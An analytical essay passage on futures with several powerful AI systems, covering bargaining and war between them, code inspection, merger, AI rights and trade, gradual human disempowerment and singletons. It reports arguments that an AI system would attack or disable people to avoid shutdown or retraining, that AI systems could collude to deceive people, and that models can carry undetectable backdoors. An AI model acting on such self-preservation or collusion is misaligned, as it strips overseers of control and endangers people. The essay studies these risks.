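In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems, as examples of how to assess the risk from particular uses of AI. An indicator for the danger in Lo and Zhao's model would have to compare how much repair AI systems can do for themselves with how much people can do for them. It would need to detect even a small capacity for self-repair, because in the worked example with 90% accuracy, AI stops gaining anything from helping people when it can do only 6% as much repair as they can.

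## Several powerful AI systems: balance, war or merger

Lo and Zhao's AI lineages grow, fail and recover, but never negotiate with one another. Powerful AI systems with different aims might threaten each other, agree to divide resources, or merge. Writers call a world with several such systems multipolar if none of them can impose its will on the rest. A multipolar world's survival depends on whether the systems can avoid war. The way they avoid it would also affect people's place in that world.

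### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 other models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

The lead passes between companies less often than new records are set, because a company can beat its own best model. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. Google's two records lasted 16 and 23 days, whereas OpenAI held the lead for six or seven months at a time. Some leads were too small to be certain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place by less than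 one point, and its score had a margin of error of about three points either way.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are months behind the leading models. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the average gap had grown slightly, from three months in their organisation's October 2025 analysis to four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for skill at attacking and defending computers. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

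Several developers have similar test scores, although one has led most of the time and every leading model has come from the United States. But test scores are a poor measure of power. A model four months behind may run on far fewer chips, and the chips belong to companies rather than to the models. If AI systems came to do most AI research, a four-month lead could also matter much more than it does today.

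Frequent changes of leader might help rival AI systems coexist, as changing seasons may help Hutchinson's plankton. But an AI system that could foresee a rival overtaking it, as algae can't, might attack while it was still ahead.

### Why both sides might fight when both would lose

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders don't avoid this loss by agreeing to the division they expect a war to produce.

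Suppose two AI systems, A and B, must divide a resource of size 1, such as the computing power of all the world's data centres. If they fought a war, A would win with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would suffer damage worth 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both sides as fighting. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the total damage from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

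Rivals can still fail to agree on a division within the range if each knows something about itself that the other doesn't. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. If A knows that war would cost B 0.1, it demands 0.7 and B accepts. Now suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B 0.1. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3. Demanding 0.9 gives A 0.9 if B accepts and 0.5 if B fights, for an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A therefore demands 0.9, despite a 40% risk of war.

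A could ask B how much B would lose in a war, but B would give a low figure whether or not it was true. In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, so the warning changed little. A threat is more convincing when it comes with a step that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising an army, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

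Rivals may also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It might have got better terms by proving its strength, but a country that reveals its plans helps its enemy prepare for them.

### When one side is about to become stronger

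Even rivals that know everything about each other can face a commitment problem, in which one side can't bind itself to a promise that it will later have reason to break. Suppose systems A and B are competing for resources worth 1 a period, and war would permanently lower each side's expected payoff by 0.1 a period. Both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in the next period and stay there. A could then expect 0.8 a period from fighting, so it will accept nothing less in a settlement, which leaves B with at most 0.2. If B fights now, it can expect 0.3 a period.

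A would promise B more than 0.3 per period to prevent the war, but nothing makes A keep that promise once it is stronger. A can offer B extra in the present period, but at most the whole resource.

Whether that is enough depends on how much B values the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, B values income in the next period at 95% of the same income now. Fighting is then worth 0.3/(1 − 0.95) = 6 to B. The best possible peace gives B everything now and 0.2 in every later period, which is worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4.8, so B attacks.

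| Discount factor | Value to B of fighting now | Value to B of the best peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.875 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 20.8 |

In this example, patience makes war more likely, because one generous payment is worth little compared with a long future of small shares. Patience often helps rivals cooperate, since each has more to lose if cooperation breaks down. A machine that expected to run for centuries and cared about all of them would be very patient. The result also doesn't require war to do permanent damage. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.1 just once, fighting would be worth 7.9 to B, and the best peace only about 3.

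Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. One kind arises when the disputed thing, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, will affect later bargaining. Chips and power stations would create the same problem for AI systems, because a system that gave some up to keep the peace would be weaker in the next dispute.

A slow shift is less dangerous. If A's chance of winning rose by three percentage points a period, it would take ten periods to reach 0.9, and A could always offer B enough to prevent an attack. If A offered only what was needed, B would get 87% of the resource in the first period and less in each later one. By the end, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A could leave it with nothing. The two would have stayed at peace, but B would not have survived if it needed any of the resource to keep running.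 A system that cared about its survival above all would reject such a deal, however large its early shares.

### Letting a rival read the code

States have long used courts, hostages and alliances to make their promises more credible. Legal rights can do the same if someone can enforce them against the stronger party. Unlike a state, a program can also read another program's code before deciding how to treat it.

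In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how programs that can read each other can cooperate. Two sides may each gain by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Each side submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. One possible program attacks only if the other program's text differs from its own. If both sides submit this program, neither attacks. Neither side gains by changing its program, because the other side's program would then attack.

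This version is fragile because an extra space in one program would start a war. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues described programs that hold back when they can prove the other side will too, so programs with different texts can cooperate. In the example above, A could show B code that would keep giving B 0.4 a period after A became stronger, so B would have no reason to attack.

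Reading code would also reveal how much damage a war would do to each side, so it might remove both causes of war. But A would have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running, that it couldn't alter that code later, and that it had no hidden copy with different instructions. A chip can issue a signed record of the program it runs, but B would then have to trust whoever made the chip. A would also have to let B search for its weaknesses, which the states in Fearon's account tried to avoid.

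Modern AI systems are harder still to inspect, because their behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers rather than readable instructions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that changes its output and that no efficient test of its behaviour would find. For one simple class of models, even an inspector who saw every weight and all the training data would miss the trigger. Inspection might still work for models designed to be checked, but a rival would have little reason to trust a model that wasn't designed that way.

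### Building a joint successor

Two systems might instead build a third to pursue both their aims, then hand everything over to it. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* (2019), Wei Dai expected AI systems to reach agreement much more easily than people do, partly because they could combine their goals in a single agent.

Suppose A and B build a successor that devotes 60% of the resource to A's aims and 40% to B's in every period. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth 12 to A and 8 to B, compared with 10 and 6 if they fight now. A gives up the chance to dominate later, but it would never have had that chance because B would have attacked first. The division is permanent because A no longer exists separately and so can't break its promise.

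The danger comes during the transfer. If A hands over its data centres first, B can keep its own, so the two must transfer control together or in small steps. Both must also check that the successor has the agreed goals, which raises the problem of hidden triggers again. Either side might secretly keep a copy of itself. The two goals may also be hard to combine if the systems never stated them exactly, as with goals a model picked up in training.

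A merger of two AI systems would preserve the aims of both, but like the fusion of people and AI, it would not count as coexistence here. If every powerful system joined, they would become a single agent, and all rivalry between them would end.

### Verified limits on growth

Rivals could stay separate if they slowed the shift in power. In the example, A's chance of winning could rise to about 0.83 in one step and B would still slightly prefer the best peace to fighting. This assumes A would later settle for the least it could get by fighting. If A drove the hardest bargain possible, the limit would be about 0.63. An agreement could therefore allow some growth, but the safe amount depends on how generous the stronger side would be.

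Inspectors could count chips and measure data centres' electricity use, but they would find it much harder to measure improvements in methods. According to Epoch AI, the highest capability score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models use more computing power when they answer, so a cap on the computing power used to train a model could have missed much of this gain.

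A limit also works only if the other side can respond to a violation in time. If A could break the agreement and reach 0.9 within a week, monthly inspections might reveal the violation only after B had lost its best chance to fight. B might therefore attack on weak evidence, so a false alarm could start a war. More frequent inspections would help, but B would learn more from each one about where to strike.

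### What rivalry would mean for people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that if there were 20 superintelligent systems with different goals, they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He reasoned that people couldn't take part because they couldn't reliably judge such systems by reading their code. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, has similarly argued that people can't make this kind of cooperative agreement because they can't tell an AI that will keep its word from one that only appears trustworthy.

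K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that developers could build many AI systems for limited tasks, rather than a few agents with lasting goals of their own, and use some of them to check others. He thought developers could easily keep the systems from colluding by giving them different training, information and roles. The writer David Brin has proposed that AI systems compete to expose one another's misconduct, much as a person threatened by a clever lawyer hires another lawyer.

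The experiments so far support parts of both views. Hundreds of agents colluded in the July 2026 incident, but most ran on the same or similar models. The mixed team's failure in the orchard suggests that variety may hinder collusion among today's systems, as Drexler hoped. But companies now sell agents that carry out long, loosely defined tasks, which are broader than the limited services he described.

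More capable systems might overcome their differences, using the same methods that could prevent war between them. If two systems can read each other's code well enough to trust a peace agreement, they can also trust an agreement to deceive people. Yudkowsky similarly argues that setting AI systems against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Drexler's checks work best when the systems can't make credible promises to one another in secret, but that also makes war harder for them to avoid.

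People could benefit from rivalry between AI systems if both sides wanted their help. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and people's support would raise either side's chance of winning by 0.05. A would have reason to offer people up to 0.05 of the resource for their support, or up to 0.1 if they would otherwise join B. But if A and B merged or agreed on a permanent division, they would no longer need allies, so the offers would stop. People who could neither win a war nor help another side win would have to rely on goodwill or earlier promises.

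In European history, rival powers have both divided up weaker countries and protected them. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. Belgium was also weaker than its neighbours, but in 1839 the great powers guaranteed its neutrality, largely because each wanted to stop the others from controlling it. The guarantee lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Poland and Belgium could raise armies and find allies abroad, whereas people might have nothing comparable to offer a superintelligent system.

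A war between AI systems could also harm people without either side intending it. In Fearon's model, each side counts only its own losses, so if a war would poison farmland that neither side used, the damage wouldn't make either more willing to compromise.

### AI-run states that compete

Even systems that started out caring for people might come under pressure to stop. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion essay published in Scientific American in November 2023, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One tries to satisfy its people's every wish. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful and might take over its neighbour. It might eventually get rid of its own people too.

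The strength of this pressure depends on whether spending on people grows with the economy. Suppose a country that spends nothing on people can reinvest all its income and grow by 10% a year. Two others start at the same size and spend a fifth of their income on people in the first year. One spends the same absolute amount every year after that, while the other always spends a fifth of its income.

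| Years | Size if spending stays fixed, compared with a rival that spends nothing | Size if spending is always a fifth of income, compared with the same rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 63% |
| 50 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 80% | 16% |

The country with fixed spending never falls below 80% of its rival's size, because the cost of its people becomes a tiny share of a growing economy. If each side's chance of winning a war were proportional to its size, this country would win about 44% of the time, which would give it a strong position in Fearon's model. A country therefore falls much further behind its rival if it keeps raising its people's standard of living than if it keeps them alive in modest comfort. Even the smaller handicap could be fatal if the larger side almost always won.

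The calculation also relies on growth that can't last. An economy that grew by 10% a year would be nearly 14,000 times as large after a century, and would probably run short of energy or land long before then. Once growth stopped, a country that took land from feeding people and used it for machines would gain a lasting advantage over one that didn't. Two countries with secure borders might both keep feeding their people anyway. They could also agree on a minimum that each would spend on its people, but this would need the same inspection and enforcement as a limit on growth.

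Scientific American's essay predicts that AI will enter existing institutions first, for example in companies that people own but machines run. The owners of these companies could want to dominate even if the machines did not. Competition could then push the companies to cut what they paid everyone else long before AI governed a country. The essay recommends that people stay economically useful and stop AI from increasing inequality, but it offers no specific rules for doing either.

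The essay also suggests that people might keep a niche of their own. Bacteria survived the arrival of animals, and some now live inside them. People need oxygen and food, which machines don't, so machines might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. Different needs can allow coexistence, as they did for Tilman's algae, but growing food requires land and sunlight, and solar panels powering data centres would compete for both.

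## Trade and legal rights between people and AI systems

People who couldn't win a war against AI, or help another side win one, might still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that everyday trade could keep people and AI systems at peace, but only if the law lets AI systems trade for themselves. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can already. Their argument requires AI systems to pursue goals and respond to incentives, but not to feel anything.

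### Why each side would strike first

Today the law treats an AI system as the property of the company that built it. If a capable system's goals only partly match the company's, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals match better, and the police and courts will side with the company if the system resists. The system can't pursue its goals once someone has shut it down or retrained it, so it has a reason to disable the people who could do that.

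Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with a table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is what AI gets and the second is what people get. An "attack" by people includes shutting a system down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people hold back, AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If people attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. AI gets more by attacking in either case, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

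The threat of punishment doesn't change this, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. If people could still make the system work for them but had to treat it somewhat better, it might get 1,500 for obeying while they got 3,500. The system would then get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible, because giving the system at least 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever the system gained from it would come at their expense.

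### From one exchange to many

A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one to swap a vaccine design for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, and either side can end the series by attacking. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

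The series must have no known end. Otherwise, each side would attack just before the last exchange, or earlier if it expected the other to do so. The count of 1,667 also depends on valuing a distant gain as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed for peace, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each side valued the next exchange at 99.9% of the present one, even an endless series would be worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For peace to be worth more, each side must value the next exchange at more than 99.94% of the present one. That lets each side discount the following year by almost 20% if exchanges are daily, but by less than 0.06% if they are yearly.

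A more serious weakness is that the model adds up the gains from trade over time but gives the winner of a war a single fixed sum. A winner could keep using what it seized. If those resources let it earn 4 per round alone, trade at 3 per round would never catch up. Peace therefore requires the stronger side to earn more by trading with people than by taking over their land, chips and power stations.

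Even then, trading is the better choice only if the other side trades too. If peaceful trade is worth a total of V to AI, trading is better for it than attacking only if it estimates that the chance of people also trading is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). This threshold is 50% if V is 6,000 and 10% if V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible, and they see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to trade.

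They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and a review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. The parties in all these cases had similar needs and abilities, so the evidence may not apply to an AI system that can learn to do everything humans do.

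The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AI systems. People can control weaker ones without granting them rights, and a system that could win a war with almost no losses, and had no use for human work, would have no reason to trade. Rights could help a system reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI a right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. If these limits failed, people would face the commitment problem that arises when a rival is about to become stronger.

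### When AI is better at everything

Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at every task. Suppose an AI system running on one chip can write reports or, by controlling a robot, repair machines. A person can do both, but more slowly.

| | Reports an hour | Repairs an hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on one chip | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

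Suppose a person can write one report or make two repairs in an hour, while an AI system can write 100 reports or make ten repairs. If the system trades four reports for each repair, the person can spend the hour making two repairs and receive eight reports instead of writing one. The two repairs would have taken the system as long as writing 20 reports, so it gains 12 after giving the person eight. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning that they give up fewer reports for each repair than the system does.

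Trade with people benefits an AI system only if their work saves a resource it is short of. Because an AI system can copy itself, it would run short of chips or electricity before it ran short of time. Salib and Goldstein point out that people don't need advanced chips to live, so a system short of chips could hire people and pay them in energy or medicine. If it was short of energy, feeding people would use energy it needed, and it would be better off doing the work itself and taking the energy for itself.

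### Wages below the cost of food

Comparative advantage ensures that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't ensure that either can live on the gains. Suppose machines can do a day's human work for 50 cents and a day's food costs 5 dollars. No employer will pay a person more than 50 cents for that work. The person is still better off with 50 cents than with nothing, so trade continues, but a day's pay buys only a tenth of a day's food.

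Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could become very rich by maintaining computers, because AI systems would value the chip time this saved. In the example, though, no one would pay more for a repair than the price of the ten reports that an AI system would give up by doing the repair itself. If chips became ten times cheaper and the price of reports fell with them, that limit would fall too. High wages therefore depend on chips staying scarce, while chip makers are trying to produce as many as they can.

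Working horses reached this limit in the twentieth century. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Horses could still do useful work, and at a low enough wage every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

The comparison with horses works better for wages than for survival. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. People own land, houses and shares, and someone with 36,500 dollars invested at 5% a year receives 5 dollars a day without working. AI could make such investments more profitable. But the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned only about 2% of its wealth. These adults would need a share of other people's returns, through a basic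 income or a public investment fund, before their wages fell below the cost of food.

### Land, electricity and water

Food may cost more than 5 dollars a day if machines compete for the land that grows it. So far, their demand for electricity and water is small worldwide. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and projects about 945 for 2030. It estimates their water use at about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. Farming uses several thousand times as much. But data centres are concentrated in certain places. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015.

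Land is even less of a constraint today. A solar farm produces an average of roughly 10 watts per square metre, so generating 945 terawatt-hours a year would take about 11,000 square kilometres of panels. Farming uses about 48 million square kilometres. But the agency's projection implies that demand doubles about every five years. If that continued after 2030, the panels powering data centres would need as much land as all of today's farming in about 60 more years. A small overlap could therefore become a large one well within a century, although this extrapolation is not a forecast.

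Machines could also make food unaffordable without occupying most farmland. There are about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person, and solar panels on that area would produce about 480 kilowatt-hours a day. If electricity sold for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and cost 4 cents to produce, the landowner would earn 4.80 dollars a day. A farmer who now pays little for land would have to pay the landowner as much, which would nearly double the price of a day's food. Moravec expected robot industries to price people out in this way. Only people who owned land would receive the higher rent to offset the price of food.

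Machines are unlikely to bid that much while sunny deserts are empty. *The Limits to AIs*, a speculative essay Bardi wrote with Claude's help, estimates that 30 to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but suitable for people. It compares the border between this land and land better suited to solar power to the treeline on a mountain. Trees shade out grass below the line, but grass survives above it, where trees can't grow.

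The essay also predicts that machines will move most of their activity into space. In space near the Earth, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre at all hours, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. A panel in orbit therefore receives as much light as about seven on the ground, so it saves money only if launching and maintaining it costs less than installing those seven. Machines in space would also have to shed waste heat, survive radiation and find a source of minerals.

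Trees can't grow above the treeline, but machines could put solar panels in cloudy regions if electricity became valuable enough, so the border would move with prices. Bardi also expects AI to mine the minerals people have left in the ground. He expects a smaller human population to remain, recycling metal from old cities and perhaps having to return to farming. This could count as coexistence in the sense used here, but people would have little say in it.

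### Institutions that no longer need people

A basic income, and even the right to collect rent, lasts only as long as governments uphold it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they have needed people to function. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Even cruel regimes have depended on human work, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

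AI could end this dependence without any system seizing power. The competitive pressure that Hendrycks described would push companies to replace workers with machines, as would taxes on wages and safety rules that don't apply to software. When people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which gives employers another reason to use machines. As governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, they have less reason to listen to citizens. AI companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

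Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable at first while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, machines might price them out of necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread AI use to lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late on that path, by ensuring that people could still get what they need.

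Oil-rich states provide a partial test of whether citizens keep political power when their government doesn't need their taxes. Several governments that live mainly on oil income tax their citizens lightly and give them little political power. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can outlast the need for taxpayers. But even a government with plenty of oil needs people to serve as police and soldiers, and AI might remove that need too.

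The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out organised opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore set off political conflict long before AI could run an economy, and that conflict could change which systems companies build and how people use them.

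This is a good objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, so strikes become less effective as machines take over the work. Opposition has its best chance early on, but at that point the harm is still small and many people are benefiting from AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect economic power to help companies defeat laws that would protect human jobs.

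Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough to keep people in charge. A company's obedient AI could cut costs by replacing workers, and a government's could make the government less dependent on voters. To protect their interests, ordinary people would need AI systems of their own that were powerful enough to oppose these, and the money to run them.

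*Instrumental succession* describes how human control could fade inside the companies that build AI. Theorists have long expected a system with a fixed goal to protect itself, acquire resources and improve its abilities. Companies now do these things for their models by guarding them against theft, buying chips for them and training them to be more capable, and they increasingly give this work to the models themselves. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, while engineers mostly gave directions and checked the results. The essay compares this shift to a self-driving car that learns from its driver until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

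This figure shows how much work the company has handed over, but writing code is different from deciding what to build, so it doesn't measure lost control. Control would be at risk if engineers could no longer check the work properly. The essay also suggests that the interests of an advanced AI and its controllers might converge, so that nobody would need to seize anything. That would do little to reassure people outside the company. The essay recommends that people keep merging with AI, which would end their coexistence as separate populations.

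### When the stronger side writes the law

Salib and Goldstein answer the objection that law merely follows power by pointing out that judges, police and company managers mostly obey existing rules, which take time to change. Those rules could restrain people while they are stronger than AI systems. If AI systems later did the work of judges and police, the same rules would protect people only as long as those systems applied them.

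Salib and Goldstein don't think AI systems necessarily need the vote. Foreign companies and non-citizens can own property safely without it, because a government that took too much would lose the benefits of dealing with them. If AI systems came to govern, people could be in the same position, with their property safe only while they had something useful to offer.

Being economically useful has not always protected people from having their wealth seized, because those who carry out a seizure can profit even when it makes the country poorer. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition took the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent and used it to find more victims. Portugal lost trade, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there, but the Inquisition kept the money and the king could do little to stop it.

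Stronger parties have also rewritten the law when they wanted something badly enough. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. After prospectors found gold there, the US Congress took the land in 1877 without the consent that the treaty required. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed compensation. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

The economist Robin Hanson was more hopeful in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that AI systems will need property law to deal with one another, so they would risk weakening their own protection if they took people's property. This argument is strongest if there are many AI owners and each fears losing its property next. But a stronger group can keep the law for its own members and exclude everyone else, as the United States did when it protected its citizens' property while taking land from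 Native Americans. AI systems could exclude people in the same way, because the line between people and machines would be easy to draw.

Law can therefore protect the weaker side only while the stronger side would lose something by breaking it. As long as AI depends on human repair, people can withhold it. Salib and Goldstein also suggest building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. This would hurt AI more than people, since most everyday computing runs on simpler hardware. It might deter an open attack, but it would be little use against gradual disempowerment, because destroying the world's chip industry would seem too extreme a response to any single rent increase or change in the law.

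## Whether one dominant machine intelligence would last

An AI that nobody could challenge would have little to lose by ignoring people's legal rights. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land.

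A singleton may be a machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or even a moral code, if its followers treat one another so much better than outsiders that everyone joins. A singleton may be good, bad or neutral. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background rules, so people would hardly notice it day to day.

Rivals could create a singleton by merging, or a company could create one unintentionally. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. The project would have to decide whose instructions the AGI followed. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which might then become a world government in practice.

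A singleton can last even if its aims change. A world republic whose voters chose new policies every decade would be a durable singleton without lock-in. Lock-in means that some institution or set of values stays fixed for a very long time. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes value lock-in as a point after which the values that control actions stop changing. To achieve this, a machine would have to keep its original goals as well as stay in power.

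### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could control competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines uploads, human minds copied into computers, that save effort by buying arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialised software. Some still do these things themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but more efficient minds gradually outcompete them. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nothing is conscious. In a milder version, minds stay conscious but do dull work without a break, because time spent on friendship, jokes or music puts them at a disadvantage.

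Bostrom calls agents that still value such things eudaemonic. They might run out of resources and die out, or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Surviving this way would count as coexistence in the sense used here, but he considers it a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

Bostrom prefers to change which types of agent succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic agents, because preventing harmful types from arising would not be enough. Error checks can stop copying mistakes, but agents also change as they learn, grow and combine skills in new ways. Some people would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

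Suppose the wealth of agents that only work grows by 5% a year and that of eudaemonic agents by 3%, and the two groups start equal. If a government uses a tax to move one percentage point of growth from the first group to the second each year, both grow by 4% and neither outgrows the other. But a neighbouring territory that has only agents that work, and no such tax, grows by 5%. If the two territories start at the same size, the neighbour is about 120 times as large after 500 years. Competition between governments therefore undoes the effect of the tax. A singleton has no neighbours, so it can keep the tax.

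Bostrom says we have no strong reason to assume that competition will lead to either of these worlds, or that it won't. The claim that only a singleton could prevent them is also open to doubt. As the example of AI-run countries showed, a fixed minimum for people takes a shrinking share of a growing economy, so a country might keep providing it without falling much further behind. Bostrom describes another way to avoid these worlds, in which eudaemonic agents join the winning side of a war and all members of that side bind themselves permanently to the alliance. He regards such an alliance as a kind of singleton, which the agents could have created without the war.

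### How past totalitarian states ended

No state has ever ruled the world, but some have tried to control everything inside their borders. A chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan (extracts in Econlib, 2005) describes how such regimes ended. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years and fell to foreign armies. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China live more normally. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites foreign defeat in the first case and successors who loosened control in the other two.

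Caplan asked whether these short lives were inevitable or a matter of luck. Totalitarian rulers, he argued, need successors as committed as they are. Shutting those successors off from the world makes the country fall behind its rivals, but otherwise they see how people live elsewhere and lose their conviction. He concluded that the greatest dangers were technology that makes succession easier and political movement towards a world government.

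In a later discussion on Econlib, a reader took Caplan to mean that such regimes could last indefinitely if later rulers were as ruthless as the founders, and asked why so many later rulers had lost their nerve. One possible answer was that they could see how prosperous the West was. But Caplan's main cases are few, and North Korea doesn't fit the pattern well. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice. The country has fallen far behind economically, as Caplan would expect, but the regime has not loosened control, even with a much richer South Korea next door.

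A single dominant machine intelligence would have no foreign enemies and no dying leader to replace. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes death as a natural limit on how long values and power persist, one that digital rulers could escape. Bostrom lists other protections that disappear under a single world government: people can't emigrate, no better-run country can overtake it or intervene, and nobody inside can point to a successful alternative.

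Human rulers also depend on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces did not storm the Russian parliament building as the leaders of a coup had planned, and the coup collapsed. A machine government could use copies of a system it had already tested for loyalty. This would make mutiny less likely, but if something led one copy to disobey, it might lead the rest to disobey too.

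### What it would take to last a million years

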